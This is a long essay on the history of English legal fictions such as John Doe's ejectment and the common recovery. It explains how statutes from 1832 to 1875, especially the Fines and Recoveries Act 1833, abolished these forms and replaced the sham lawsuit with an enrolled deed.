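# How legal fictions end: statutes that abolish a form after its substance has moved

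## What a legal fiction is and which English statutes ended them

A legal fiction is a statement that a court knows to be false but treats as true in order to reach a result. English courts relied on fictions for centuries, and some ordinary lawsuits could not go ahead without one. Until 1852, for example, an owner who wanted to get land back from an occupier sued through an invented tenant, usually called John Doe. Doe was said to have leased the land from the owner before an intruder threw him out. The judges knew that neither Doe nor the lease existed. But a lease is valid only if the person granting it had a right to the land, so deciding Doe's claim in practice meant deciding the owner's.

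The UK Parliament's *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* ended the fiction of Doe. Under section 168, the claimant instead began the lawsuit with a writ, a formal royal command, addressed by name to the people in possession of the land. Section 207 gave a judgment in the new proceeding the same effect as one in the old, so an owner could still recover whatever he could have recovered before the Act.

The form is the procedure, wording or title that the law officially recognises, here a lawsuit by John Doe. The substance is who in fact benefits, decides or can bring about the result. Here that was the owner, who ran the case and took the land if he won.

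### Definitions

The best-known modern definition of a legal fiction comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who wrote a series of articles on the subject in 1930 and 1931. Soifer's *Constitutional Fictions* (1992) quotes Fuller's definition: a fiction is either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". The second part depends on usefulness rather than on what the speaker knows, and seems to cover a false statement that lawyers keep repeating for convenience without giving its falsity much thought.

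Shmilovits's *Legal Fictions in Private Law* (2022) gives a shorter definition of a fiction, as a false assumption that a court knowingly relies on. The example is the maxim that everybody knows the law. In May 1799 Parliament extended the crime of malicious shooting to the high seas. In June Richard Bailey committed it on a ship that news of the change could not have reached. The court applied the maxim and convicted him, and the penalty was death. George III pardoned him on the advice of the judges who had tried him. The maxim still applies to people accused of wrongdoing, so the nineteenth-century reforms did not remove every fiction.

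Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, argues that the definition of a legal fiction as a knowingly false statement is incomplete and belongs to a particular period. On Petroski's account, legal writers have generally called something a fiction when they saw no point in justifying it further to people outside the law. That may well be how lawyers use the label, but the narrower definition is more convenient for studying how fictions end, because a historian can check whether a particular false statement kept appearing in court papers.

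Some other legal arrangements are easily confused with fictions. One is the disused procedure, which involves no false statement. According to the legal historian Maitland (1909), in *The Forms of Action at Common Law*, by the eighteenth century claimants could in theory still bring many of the old actions for land but no longer did.

A bare title is ownership in name, with little or no benefit or control. Suppose a man holds a field in trust for his niece, and his only duty is to transfer it when she asks. He is the legal owner, but a buyer or a tax collector can learn very little from that fact about who benefits from the field.

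A constitutional convention is an unwritten rule about how people use a legal power. The British monarch can legally refuse assent to a bill that both Houses of Parliament have passed, but by convention does not, and no monarch has done so since 1708.

Fictions, disused procedures, bare titles and conventions raise different problems for anyone who proposes repeal. Parliament can abolish a fiction without harming anyone if it provides a direct way to reach the same result. Abolishing a disused procedure removes an option, and it is hard to be sure that nobody was keeping it in reserve. Abolishing a bare title takes something from its holder, so the statute has to specify who receives it. A convention involves no false statement that Parliament could remove. A statute could abolish the monarch's power of refusal, but this would change the law to match a practice that would have continued anyway.

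### Maine's sequence

In *Ancient Law* (1861), the jurist Henry Maine argued that opinion and need run ahead of the law in what he called progressive societies. He identified three agencies that close the gap, in a fixed order: fictions, then equity, then legislation. Maine used "equity" to mean a body of rules that grows up beside the original law and is held to override it because its principles are superior. Unlike a fiction, equity interferes with the old law openly. Its authority rests on the principles themselves, whereas a statute binds because a legislature passed it, whatever its merits.

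Maine used "fiction" much more broadly than English lawyers did, to cover any assumption that hides a change in a rule whose wording stays the same. In that sense the whole of English case law rests on a fiction, because judges change the rules and speak as if they were only finding them. Maine began with the narrower Roman *fictio*, a false allegation that the other side could not deny, such as the allegation that a foreigner was a Roman citizen. The English courts had close equivalents. The King's Bench took cases that belonged to other courts by accepting that the defendant was already in the custody of its marshal, and the Exchequer did so by accepting that the plaintiff owed money to the king.

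Maine thought legal fictions had once been useful because they let a society improve its law without offending people who disliked change. He thought the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who ridiculed them, had missed this. But Maine also believed that fictions had long outlived their usefulness. After a fiction has served its purpose, he wrote, the old rule stays in the system but "it is a mere shell", with a new rule operating underneath. He objected partly because this makes the law hard to arrange. A textbook writer has to decide whether to put the working rule where it appears to belong or where it really belongs, and sensible people will choose differently.

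It is less clear how far the sequence can be relied on. Maine said he knew of no case in which the order was reversed, but he drew mainly on Rome and England, and he conceded that the early history of equity is obscure everywhere. He also allowed that two of the agencies may operate together. In England they did so for a very long time, with some courts using fictions extensively while another administered equity. So the sequence describes the order in which the agencies appear, but it can't be used to predict when a legislature will abolish what the courts have created. In 1861, nine years after Parliament abolished the John Doe fiction, Maine still found fictions "abundant" in English law, though partly because he defined them broadly.

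### Writs, forms of action and entails

English legal fictions grew up around the writ. From the Middle Ages, claimants had to buy one to bring a case in the king's common-law courts. Shmilovits describes the original writ as a strip of parchment about eleven inches long, in Latin, sealed and usually addressed to the sheriff of a county. The wording was mostly fixed in advance. In a writ of debt from 1318, the king orders the sheriff to command one man to pay another twenty pounds or come to court and explain why he has not. The claimant supplied little more than the names, the place and the sum. The operative words of that writ barely changed in six centuries.

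Each type of claim had its own writ and procedure, which lawyers together called a form of action. The form determined how the court could make the defendant appear, what words he used to deny the claim, whether a jury tried the case, and how the winner could enforce the judgment. Maitland compared the forms to pigeon-holes, each with its own rules and precedents. The claimant chose a form at the start and could not change it later. If he chose wrongly he lost, however good his case, and if his grievance fitted none of the forms he had no remedy. This helps explain why lawyers preferred to describe a new grievance, falsely, as an old one. Maitland wrote that by the eighteenth century the courts supposed that officials had issued writs they never issued, and that steps had taken place which never did.

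A second complication was that England had two systems of civil justice. The common-law courts (the King's Bench, the Common Pleas and the Exchequer) worked through writs and forms of action. The Court of Chancery, under the Lord Chancellor, administered equity. (The office that issued the writs was also called the Chancery.) The two systems could treat the same piece of land differently. If one man held land in trust for another, a common-law court treated the trustee as the owner, while the Court of Chancery made him use the land for the other man's benefit.

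Landowners also used sham lawsuits to escape entails. The holder of an entail (or estate tail) could live on the land and collect the rents, but he could not freely sell it, and at his death it had to pass to his lineal heirs. The common recovery was a collusive lawsuit that turned the entail into full ownership. Landowners used a related device, the fine, to transfer land or bar claims to it through a pretended lawsuit that ended in a recorded compromise.

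### The statutes of 1832 to 1875

Parliament removed most of this apparatus in a little over forty years.

| Statute | Dates | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of Process Act 1832 | Passed 1832 | The separate original writs for personal actions (claims for debts, damages or goods) |
| Real Property Limitation Act 1833 | Passed 24 July 1833; no new actions after 31 December 1834 | About 60 old actions for land |
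| Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 | Passed 28 August 1833; none begun after 31 December 1833 | The fine and the common recovery |
| Common Law Procedure Act 1852 | Passed 30 June 1852; in force 24 October 1852 | The invented tenant, various false allegations, and the need to name a form of action in the writ |
| Judicature Acts 1873 to 1875 | First Act passed 5 August 1873; in force 1875 | The remaining forms of action, and the separate administration of law and equity |

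The first of these was a modest measure. According to Hansard, Lord Tenterden, the Lord Chief Justice, introduced it in the House of Lords on 1 March 1832, saying that the courts' forms of proceeding differed greatly and that it was highly desirable to make them uniform. The Act provided a single writ for personal actions, but the plaintiff still had to name one of the old forms in the writ. Section 3 of the *Common Law Procedure Act 1852* removed that requirement.

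Historians differ over when the forms of action ended. Shmilovits puts the end of the writ system in 1852. Maitland thought the 1852 blow was "not heavy enough", because lawyers went on treating the personal forms as distinct until the Judicature Acts. He counted about 72 forms of action in 1830 and about 12 in 1874. The 60 or so actions for land that Parliament abolished in 1833 account for nearly all the difference.

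The claim to test is that these statutes mostly confirmed changes that had already happened. On this view, each was a ratifying statute, one that removes a form and openly grants what people could already obtain through it. The UK Parliament came close to saying so in the full title of the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833*, which describes the Act as abolishing the two sham lawsuits and substituting "more simple Modes of Assurance" (an assurance is a document that transfers land).

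The list of actions that Parliament spared in 1833 is better evidence than the title. Maitland says that claimants had long used ejectment, the action with the invented tenant, in place of all or almost all of the actions that the Real Property Limitation Act abolished. Parliament kept ejectment and two writs of dower, by which a widow claimed her share of her husband's land, because she could not bring ejectment until somebody had marked out that share. It also kept *quare impedit*, the usual action in disputes over the right to appoint a parish clergyman, because ejectment did not work in those disputes. The dower writs and *quare impedit* lasted until 1860, when Parliament replaced them with new actions. Legislators seem to have checked, form by form, whether claimants already had another way to the same result.

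Some details of the Real Property Limitation Act fit less well with the idea that it abolished a form after its substance had moved. The colony of New South Wales adopted the whole Act in 1837, and the Legislative Council's *An Act for adopting a certain Act of Parliament* includes its text. Section 2 gave most claimants twenty years to recover land, and section 34 extinguished the title of anyone who let the time run out. Those rules about who owns land go well beyond tidying up procedure. Section 37 gave extra time, until the end of May 1835, to claimants who could bring one of the abolished actions but had no right of entry. Ejectment depended on that right, which allowed a claimant to go onto the land and take possession. Parliament evidently thought that a few people might still need the old actions.

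The Judicature Acts are the hardest case for the claim that statutes abolish a form after its substance has moved. The *Supreme Court of Judicature Act 1873* was, by its title, an Act to constitute a Supreme Court and improve the administration of justice. The last forms of action ended during that much larger reorganisation. The barrister Arthur Wilson, in *The Supreme Court of Judicature Acts 1873 and 1875*, divided its provisions into the organisation of the courts, the substance of the law, and procedure. Only procedure is obviously about form. The most important change, that one court should administer law and equity together, is still in force under section 49 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 (*Concurrent administration of law and equity*), which requires English courts to continue the practice.

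Shmilovits adds that only some fictions disappeared smoothly along with the forms of action. Some of these had only decided which court could hear a case, and others were verbal formulas that no lawyer took seriously as a reason for the result. Section 49 of the 1852 Act covered formulas of this second kind, requiring pleaders to omit, among other things, the statement that a trespass had happened "with Force and Arms". But lawyers had come to treat certain other fictions as the actual legal basis for a decision, and those survived the reforms. In Shmilovits's view, they then did more harm than before, because the old system no longer constrained them.

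## Why fictitious forms were left standing for centuries, and what brought repeal

In 1833 Parliament replaced the common recovery, a sham lawsuit over land, with a deed. William Blackstone, an Oxford law professor and later a judge, had recommended this in 1766 in the second volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the best-known English law book of the century. By then few lawyers defended the recovery as a sensible way to deal with land, so ignorance does not explain the delay.

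### What depended on the fictions

Courts could not simply abandon the fictions, because every claim still needed a writ and some of the writs that eighteenth-century lawyers relied on did not exist. If a judge had admitted that a writ was missing, he would have had to accept that there was no case. Maitland thought that without the fictions "the whole system would have fallen to pieces".

Judges also could not openly change the rule. In the thirteenth century the Chancery and the king's court had some freedom to invent writs for new kinds of wrong. According to Maitland, they lost most of it as Parliament became established, because Parliament resented anything that looked like legislation without its consent. Maitland adds that judges and textbook writers had to present the forms as a rational scheme for as long as people used them, which made it hard to be truthful about their history.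 This probably also made it harder to call for their abolition.

Landowners relied on the forms even more directly. Anyone who bought land that had once been under an entail depended on an old fine or recovery having been completed correctly. Hansard reports that in December 1831 an MP named Spence described a Chancery decision from that week about a mistake in a fine of 1723. Later owners had mortgaged the property and it had passed through several hands, but the court held that the claimant could recover it. Spence used the case to argue for abolishing fines, and it is a good argument. But the case also shows why Parliament could not treat the old lawsuits as meaningless, which would have unsettled a great many titles at once. Abolition had to apply to the future and leave completed fines and recoveries standing.

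The reasoning behind the recovery also affected court decisions. In theory the procedure did no harm to the people who stood to take the land after the entail ended, because the court awarded them compensation from a man who had supposedly guaranteed the title. That man was the crier of the Court of Common Pleas, who was liable on paper for millions of pounds' worth of land and could not pay. Henry Brougham, a leading barrister and opposition MP, told the Commons in February 1828 that he had recently won a case about a very large estate by arguing that this compensation barred the claim. He said nobody in court smiled, because the principle was settled and the consequences were serious.

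### Fees

Some people depended on the forms for their income. John Campbell, the barrister who steered the abolition of fines and recoveries through the Commons, thought it "most marvellous" that they had lasted so long. In an April 1831 speech reported by Hansard, he attributed their survival to habit, to private interests in preventing reform, and to the officers who lived on the fees. He had heard of one lawyer who said he would rather die than consent to abolition.

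The Crown also profited from these forms. When Brougham asked some colleagues why the holder of an entail had to go to court at all, they laughed and said people had asked the same question a hundred years before. They told him the only purpose was to keep up "the King's silver, alienation fines, and other duties", which were charges on the pretended lawsuits.

Courts had a similar reason to keep the fictions that brought in business. Brougham amused the House with Roger North's old account of how the King's Bench and the Common Pleas competed for claimants. When the Common Pleas copied one of its rival's devices, Chief Justice Hale of the King's Bench protested that this altered the process of law, although his own court did the same every day.

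Brougham thought the competition mostly did not give claimants a choice. The Exchequer's fiction opened the court to everybody, but only four attorneys and sixteen clerks could practise there. It hardly ever had more than six or seven cases waiting for trial after term, while the Chief Justice of the King's Bench had recently had 850.

Brougham's best evidence about lawyers' incomes concerned ejectment. A claimant who won back his land had to bring a second lawsuit for the profits the occupier had taken in the meantime. A recent reform allowed but did not require one jury to settle both questions, and Brougham said that lawyers chose to bring two actions because a single action was less profitable. He gave no figures, and he was arguing for reform. Still, this is stronger evidence than a general complaint about greed, because the lawyers he described had a cheaper procedure and did not use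 it.

The forms usually did not stop landowners from getting what they wanted. If they had, these interests might have mattered less. A man who inherited an entailed estate during the summer vacation could go to court the following term and, "by going through certain mere forms", become its absolute owner, though he had to pay fees and wait.

Some people did lose badly. If a man died before completing a recovery, his will could not pass the land. Brougham knew of an estate that went to the wrong person because somebody had left one parcel out of the recovery. But these were separate accidents, which families probably discovered too late. They gave no organised group a strong reason to press for repeal, while the officers who collected the fees knew exactly what they would lose if the forms were abolished.

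### Blackstone's deed and Bentham's attack

Blackstone considered three ways of replacing the recovery in book 2, chapter 21, *Of Alienation by Matter of Record*. One was for Parliament to repeal the statute of 1285 that had created the entail, but he feared that this would revive still older rules and cause a great deal of litigation. Another was to give every adult holder of an entail full ownership at once, since he could already obtain it whenever he pleased. Blackstone objected that this might be hard on the people next in line. Nobody could complete a recovery between the law terms, which were sometimes nearly five months apart, and if the holder died during that gap, the people next in line kept their chance of the land.

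Blackstone's third option was to let the holder break the entail by a solemn deed, made in term time and enrolled in a court of record. He thought this avoided both objections. Landowners in the American colonies already used such deeds, and an English statute from the reign of James I let the officials handling a bankruptcy sell the bankrupt's entailed land by an enrolled deed. Blackstone added that a fee on each enrolment could provide for the officers whose income came from recoveries, if anyone was worried about them.

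Blackstone treated even the accidents of the old procedure carefully. No one had designed the chance that a man might die during a court vacation to protect his relatives, yet Blackstone counted its loss against one reform and preserved it in another by requiring that the deed be made in term time. He was also willing to pay the officers for doing less work. A proposal for abolition could hardly have been less threatening, but Parliament did not act on it for two generations.

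Blackstone had some sympathy for the judges who had allowed recoveries. He approved of their aim of freeing land from entails, and he thought the courts of his own day were right to treat the lawsuit as just a formal way of transferring land. Bentham, who had heard him lecture at Oxford, had no patience with this. Stolzenberg (1999), in *Bentham's Theory of Fictions*, collects some of his abuse. Bentham compared fiction in English law to syphilis and said it was of use to justice "exactly as swindling is to trade".

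Bentham also had two serious arguments. The first was that judges and lawyers, whom he called "Judge and Co.", kept the law obscure and roundabout because they profited from it. The second came in a late preface to *A Fragment on Government*, where he defined a legal fiction as a wilful falsehood intended to steal legislative power for people who could not, or dared not, claim it openly.

Campbell and Brougham, who both knew the courts from the inside, largely confirmed the first argument. The second accurately describes the common recovery. Parliament had made entails binding by statute, and the judges let landowners escape them without a repeal. The Irish barrister and MP Daniel O'Connell said much the same in October 1831, but as praise. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that the judges had been "more enlightened than the Legislature" and had "actually usurped the power of an Act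 of Parliament".

Bentham's argument is weaker if it implies that the legislature was deceived. Parliament had more than three centuries to stop recoveries, and many of its members owned land that they or their families had dealt with in this way. Its long acquiescence makes theft a poor description of what the judges did. The better criticism is that the fiction spared Parliament from deciding openly how long a landowner should be able to tie up an estate. Politicians could leave the judges' answer in place alongside the conflicting rule in the statute book.

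In *Legal Fictions and Legal Change in the Common Law Tradition* (2015), Del Mar defends fictions more generally as careful experiments. On this view, a court that uses a fiction suspends one requirement of a rule without announcing a new rule, and later courts can see whether the change works before anyone makes it explicit. Del Mar accepts that some fictions may have been dishonest. The theory fits the beginning of the recovery better than its later history. By 1766 the experiment had plainly succeeded, and Blackstone said as much, but no judge or official had the job of ending it. A court could accept or refuse another recovery in a single case, but it could not set up a registry for deeds or compensate a clerk.

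### Brougham's speech and the two commissions

Brougham's speech to the Commons on 7 February 1828 put the whole administration of the common law on the political agenda. He began by saying he would leave land law aside because he expected the Home Secretary, Robert Peel, to propose his own measures. Even so, he called for the immediate abolition of fines and recoveries. He used Blackstone's bankruptcy precedent and complained that the law denied honest landowners a convenience it gave the creditors of bankrupt tradesmen.

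Brougham told the House that he wanted to leave the substance of entails alone and abolish only the "ridiculous machinery" around them. He said that English law struck the right balance between tying up estates and allowing their sale, and that entails helped to preserve the aristocratic part of the constitution. This was a shrewd argument to make to a House full of landowners, though he may well have believed it.

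Peel approved of much of the speech but asked for time. When the debate resumed on 29 February, Hansard records the motion as asking the king to appoint a commission into the abuses that had crept into the administration of the law. The government appointed two. British History Online's *List of commissions and officials* (1984) gives their dates and members. The Common Law Commission, on procedure in the superior courts, began on 16 May 1828 with five members. The Real Property Commission, on the law of land, began on 6 June with five members, including Campbell. Members of both commissions received £1,200 a year.

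The commissioners came from within the legal profession, and four of the five original Common Law Commissioners had become judges by November 1830. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Commons that month that his bills followed the unanimous recommendation of the Real Property Commissioners. Paying the commissioners a salary probably helped, because it gave some very able lawyers a reason to spend their time designing simpler procedures. The salaries also drew complaints. In July 1831, Hansard reports, the MP Robert Gordon asked how much work the public was getting from twelve commissioners at £1,200 each. Another member answered that their reports had already led to five or six Acts in the last Parliament.

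The first Real Property report reached the Chancery on 11 May 1829. Lord Lansdowne praised its suggestions in the House of Lords the next year and said, according to Hansard, that fines and recoveries involved "great delay and expense, and hazard". A later textbook, which Chest of Books reproduces as *Of An Estate Tail Part 4*, explains that the proceedings had to pass through many hands, so mistakes were fairly common and the expense was always great. A shorter procedure would therefore reduce both the hazard and the expense. The textbook credits the 1833 Act to the commissioners and calls it "quite a model of legislative reform".

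### From report to statute

The commissioners' advice did not immediately produce a bill. When Lansdowne asked for one in April 1830, the Lord Chancellor replied that the recommendations were closely connected and that it would be hazardous to legislate on one before considering them all. He said the commissioners had suggested this themselves. The worry was reasonable, since changing one rule about land could easily upset another, but it meant that an urgent reform had to wait for less urgent ones.

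A new government took office in November 1830, with Brougham as Lord Chancellor. In April 1831 Campbell asked for leave to introduce his bills. No speaker opposed the motion, and Edward Sugden, a leading property lawyer from the opposing party, seconded it. Charles Wetherell wondered whether fines might be worth keeping. Much of the remaining discussion was about scheduling, because Campbell also wanted to advance a bill for a national register of deeds on a day other members had reserved for debating slavery, and the government needed the following week for parliamentary reform.

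Campbell brought in the Fines and Recoveries Bill again in October 1831. He admitted that it had no hope of passing that session and said he wanted it printed so that people would know about it. He got it through committee on 8 June 1832, the day after the Reform Act became law. Hansard records that two members asked for another postponement because the lawyers who understood the details were absent. Campbell refused, and O'Connell supported him, saying that the forms were useless, cost money and endangered titles. In July the bill stalled in the Lords, where, according to Hansard, the peer in charge postponed it because someone had suggested an important alteration. The first Parliament elected under the Reform Act passed it in August 1833.

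The change of government probably mattered more than the Reform Act. Brougham was Lord Chancellor from 1830 and Campbell became Solicitor General in 1832, so two of the people who most wanted the bill could keep bringing it back. The House of Commons elected on the old franchise had already accepted the bill with very little resistance. Parliamentary reform seems to have affected the timing mainly by taking up so much of Parliament's time in the two previous years and then freeing it.

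### Buying out the officers

Politicians on both sides assumed that an officer who lost his fees had a claim on the public. In his 1828 reply to Brougham, Peel said Parliament could either compensate the Exchequer's privileged clerks or let the existing clerks keep their privilege for life and abolish it when they died. He insisted that fear of injuring such people "ought not to obstruct any necessary or wholesome reform".

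Sugden raised the issue again when he seconded Campbell's motion in 1831. He said that some people had vested rights that Parliament could not take away without compensation, and he asked whether Campbell had calculated the expense. In the same debate, Peel said he hoped that the bills would not create new "patent places", offices granted by the Crown that the public would one day have to buy back. He feared that other recent law reforms might have done so.

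The government did have a record of the offices it might be buying out. Between 1815 and 1824 an earlier commission had examined the duties, salaries and fees of court officers, and its report on the Common Pleas, the court that handled fines and recoveries, was dated July 1819. In 1835, two years after abolishing the lawsuits, Parliament passed a separate Act to abolish certain offices connected with them. The debates establish the principle of paying the clerks, but not how much each one received.

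Nobody in these debates argued that landowners needed the clerk, but he still had a claim to compensation. He, or the person who appointed him, had treated the office as a form of property, and members of Parliament who owned property themselves were reluctant to ignore that. Compensation made abolition more expensive but also made it possible, since an officer with a pension had less reason to fight it.

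### Ideas, interests and timing

Historians have explained the reforms by the spread of Bentham's ideas, changes in the legal profession's interests, and pressure from landowners and trade. Bentham's influence is the easiest to exaggerate. He had made fictions look disgraceful, and Campbell sounded a little like him when he called fines and recoveries a disgrace and a remnant of "feudal barbarism". But according to William Twining, a Bentham scholar whom Stolzenberg quotes, Bentham thought the system was so rotten that it needed complete restructuring. The Act of 1833 was much closer to Blackstone's modest plan.

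Brougham also disagreed with Bentham about judges' fees. In the same speech in which he attacked fictions for raising fees, he proposed paying judges a small fee for each case they finished, arguing that men with secure salaries tended to do as little as possible. Peel, the Tory Home Secretary, was closer to Bentham on this point and objected that people would suspect a judge of hurrying to earn more.

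Professional interest explains the delay quite well, but it does not by itself explain why lawyers then led the campaign for repeal. Part of the answer may be that their interests differed. The most senior members of the profession had never depended much on the routine fees from recoveries. A successful barrister such as Brougham or Campbell could gain a reputation, or an office, by abolishing the procedure, while the clerks of the Common Pleas had no such prospect.

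The influence of landowners is clearest in the fate of Campbell's other project, the register of deeds. Hansard reports that landholders near Stockton petitioned against it in February 1831. Campbell said that its opponents had an interest in defeating it, and Lord Morpeth replied that a great many of them had no sinister interest. Another member later asked for Yorkshire to be left out. The register never became law. The same commission supported both the register and the Fines and Recoveries Bill, and Campbell introduced both. But the register would have required landowners to do something new with their deeds, while the Fines and Recoveries Bill let them do what they were already doing at less expense. That difference seems to explain much of the contrast in their reception.

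Pressure from trade is harder to find in this reform. Merchants had good reason to want quicker and cheaper lawsuits over debts, which fell within the Common Law Commission's work. But Brougham thought commercial law already had far fewer defects than the rest of the law, and a bankrupt trader's creditors could generally reach his entailed land without a recovery. Traders who wanted to buy land would have benefited from safer titles, as any buyer would. Judging by the debates, landowners stood to gain most from the Act of 1833, and Parliament passed it only after lawyers had drafted a version that left landowners' estates as they were.

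## How the Fines and Recoveries Act 1833 replaced a sham lawsuit with a deed

Suppose a landowner left a farm to one of his children, the father, for life. After the father's death the farm would go to the father's eldest son and the heirs of the son's body, and then to a cousin if that line ever died out. In 1830 the father collects the rents, and the son, who holds the entail, has just turned 21.

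Neither the father nor the son could sell the whole farm alone. The father could sell only the right to the rents until his own death, and the son could not enjoy the land until then. Together they could sell all of it, and they often had good reasons to cooperate. The Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style* outlines the standard family arrangement. When the son came of age, he and his father conveyed their interests to the family solicitor, who broke the entail and settled the land again. Under the new settlement, trustees could raise money for the father's debts and for the younger children, and the son received a life interest in place of the entail.

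### The common recovery in 1830

The lawsuit that broke the entail followed a fixed procedure. The University of Nottingham's *Common Recovery* describes the usual steps, which for this family would have been roughly as follows.

1. The father conveys his life interest to the family's lawyer, by a deed that also states what should happen to the farm at the end.
2. A friend of the family sues the lawyer in the Court of Common Pleas. He alleges that the farm is his and that a man named Hugh Hunt wrongly threw him off it within the last thirty years.
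3. The lawyer says that the son guaranteed his title, and calls on the son to defend it.
4. The son accepts this and says that somebody else guaranteed the title to him. He calls on the court crier, who appears under a false name.
5. The crier accepts too. He denies that Hunt threw anybody out and offers to go to trial.
6. The friend asks permission to discuss the matter with the crier in private. They leave the courtroom together and the friend comes back alone.
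7. An officer calls the crier, who does not return. The court awards the farm to the friend. It also orders the son to give the lawyer land of equal value, and the crier to give the son land of equal value.
8. The friend, now the full owner on paper, passes the farm to whoever the first deed named.

The crier had no land, so the son's future children and the cousin lost their claims to the farm and got nothing for them.

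Hugh Hunt also appears in a real recovery of 1817 that the University of Nottingham has transcribed. Thomas Ward Denison sued James Hall for property in East Markham and Tuxford, Hall called on Sir Thomas Woollaston White, and White called on "George Humphrys". White had conveyed the land to Hall by deeds dated 8 April, and the sheriff reported handing it over to Denison on 22 May. The court record lists twenty houses, ten gardens, and 405 acres each of land, meadow and pasture, though probably nobody had measured these areas. The deed to Hall is much more informative, because it records that two trustees were to hold the property for sale. The Duke of Newcastle eventually bought it.

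Each part of the script solved a particular legal problem. According to Topham's *Real Property, An Introductory Explanation Of The Law Relating To Land*, the crier was necessary because a statute of 1285 allowed people to overturn a collusive judgment if the defendant had defaulted. The friend therefore could not safely rely on suing the holder of the entail and having him fail to defend himself, so lawyers needed somebody other than the defendant to default.

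The lawyers built the rest of the argument on three court decisions about selling entailed land, although the judges had not made them to help anyone destroy an entail. The first allowed the holder of an entail to sell if he gave his heirs other land of equal value. The second treated a judgment ordering him to provide that land as equivalent to the land itself. The third accepted such a judgment against anyone, not just the holder. The heirs were then protected only if the person under the judgment owned land, and the lawyers chose a man who owned none.

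The son needed his father's cooperation because the friend could bring this kind of action only against the person who held the freehold in possession. While the father lived, that was the father or someone to whom he had conveyed his interest. If the father refused to sign the first deed, there was no suitable defendant and the son could not complete a recovery. The father therefore had a veto, although no rule expressly required his permission.

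Williams, in *Principles Of The Law Of Real Property*, called the recovery "a piece of solemn juggling" and thought it had lasted only because it benefited the community. Eventually, courts treated the right to use it as inseparable from owning an entail and held void any attempt to restrain it, including a clause in a will forbidding anyone to break the entail.

### The fine

If the father refused to cooperate, the son could still use a fine. The friend sued the son, and with the court's permission they settled the case by agreeing that the farm belonged to the friend. The court recorded the compromise, which bound the son and his descendants. According to Williams, fines were far older than recoveries and got their name because they once put an end to disputes.

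Topham explains that the son could do this without his father because a fine did not require the person in possession to take part. But the fine did not affect the cousin's rights. The son, or anyone who bought from him, received a base fee, an interest that lasted only as long as the son or any of his descendants were alive. If the line died out in 1890, the cousin's heirs could take the farm from whoever then held it. A buyer would presumably have paid much less for a farm on those terms.

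### The deed in 1834

Suppose the family had waited until 1834. The son signs a deed disposing of the farm, and the father signs it too, to show he consents. Somebody takes it to the Court of Chancery within six months for enrolment, meaning an official copies it into the public rolls. The son's future children and the cousin lose their claims, just as they would have in 1830, but nobody has to accuse Hugh Hunt of anything.

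Section 15, the Act's central provision, gave the holder of an entail "full Power to dispose of" the land, whether for full ownership or any smaller interest, defeating the claims of his own heirs and of everyone due to take the land after the entail ended. It expressly preserved interests that came before the entail, so the father's life interest was safe, and a buyer who wanted the farm immediately had to buy that too.

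The UK Parliament made the formality much simpler but was strict about it. Under section 40 the son could use any kind of deed that would have worked for a full owner, but not a will. A contract was not enough either. If he agreed to sell the farm and died before signing the deed, section 47 prevented the courts of equity from helping the buyer.

Section 41, which contained the enrolment rule, exempted leases of up to 21 years at a full market rent, or at least five-sixths of one. Once enrolled, a deed took effect under section 74 as if the law had never required enrolment. But if the son sold the farm twice and the second buyer enrolled his deed first, the second buyer got the farm.

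This amounted to a small compulsory register of deeds. Landowners had firmly resisted a general register, but families who broke an entail gave up very little privacy under this one, because a recovery already left a public record in the Common Pleas.

### Old promises and old mistakes

Section 2 prohibited any new fine or recovery after 31 December 1833. People who had obtained a writ by that date could finish the proceeding, but any other later fine or recovery was "absolutely void". The Act still had to provide for people who had promised to go through one of the old lawsuits and had not yet done so, and for people whose titles depended on a defective one.

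Section 3 dealt with promises already made to complete a fine or recovery. If the son had agreed in 1832 to complete a recovery for a buyer, after 1833 he had to make a deed under the Act instead, as far as that deed could achieve the same purposes. For any purpose it could not achieve, he had to sign a deed declaring that he wanted it to have the effect of the promised recovery, and it then had that effect. In those few cases the deed's effect still depended on what the sham lawsuit would have done, though nobody had to stage it.

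Sections 4 to 12 concerned mistakes in old lawsuits. Most of the repairs were quite generous:

- Sections 4 to 6 covered land in certain ancient royal manors, where the lord could overturn a fine or recovery completed in the king's courts. He could now do so only for his own benefit, and the family remained bound. Section 5 also validated fines and recoveries completed in courts that had no jurisdiction over the land, or no lawful authority to sit.
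- Sections 7 and 8 corrected wrong names and missing or misdescribed land, provided that the mistake was apparent from the deed made along with the lawsuit.
- Section 10 excused late enrolment of one kind of deed used to set up a recovery.

Sections 7 and 8 would have helped families like the one Brougham had described to the Commons, who lost land because somebody left a parcel out of the recovery. The sections let a private deed correct the court record, even though the record was supposed to be the source of the new title. This was sensible, because the deed usually recorded what the family intended, while the court record mostly repeated the standard wording of the sham lawsuit.

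Section 11 went further and dealt with a person who had been missing from the proceedings altogether. Suppose a trustee had held the farm's legal title all along, and the father was entitled only to the rents. In 1820 the father conveys his interest to the lawyer and the family completes a recovery, but nobody asks the trustee to join. The common-law courts recognised the trustee as the owner, so the friend has sued the wrong man and the recovery is defective. Thirty years later the son's line dies out, and the cousin's heirs find the mistake and claim the farm from a buyer who paid full price.

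Under section 11, the trustee's absence no longer invalidated the recovery if the father had held an interest lasting at least for a life, in either all the rents or whatever was left of them after other charges, and had conveyed it to the lawyer in time. Williams notes that under an earlier statute the deadline was the end of the law term in which the recovery took place. Section 11 applied whether or not the farm was leased.

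So the signature that counted was that of the person entitled to the rents, not the legal owner. This is perhaps the clearest place in the Act where Parliament preferred substance to form. The trustee remained the legal owner as before, but his omission could no longer invalidate a recovery.

However, the father did not have to be receiving any money. Section 11 applied "whether any Surplus after Payment of such Charges shall actually remain or not", so a father whose rents all went to his creditors was still the right person to sign. The test was who had a right to the benefit, which courts can usually establish from documents, rather than who actually benefited.

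These repairs destroyed unnoticed or unused claims that people like the cousin might have had because of a mistake, but Parliament was much more careful with claims that somebody had already acted on. Under section 12, the Act did not revive a fine or recovery that a court had already reversed or had refused to amend. It also did not disturb anyone already in possession of land that a valid lawsuit would have taken from him, or anyone who had dealt with the land believing that the lawsuit was invalid. Pending cases continued.

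### The protector of the settlement

The father had a veto only because the old lawsuit needed a defendant, so replacing the lawsuit with a deed could easily have removed the veto by accident. Section 22 of the 1833 Act therefore created the office of "protector of the settlement" and gave it to the owner of the first life interest (or similar interest) that came before the entail under the same settlement. Topham describes the protector as a new officer who takes the father's place.

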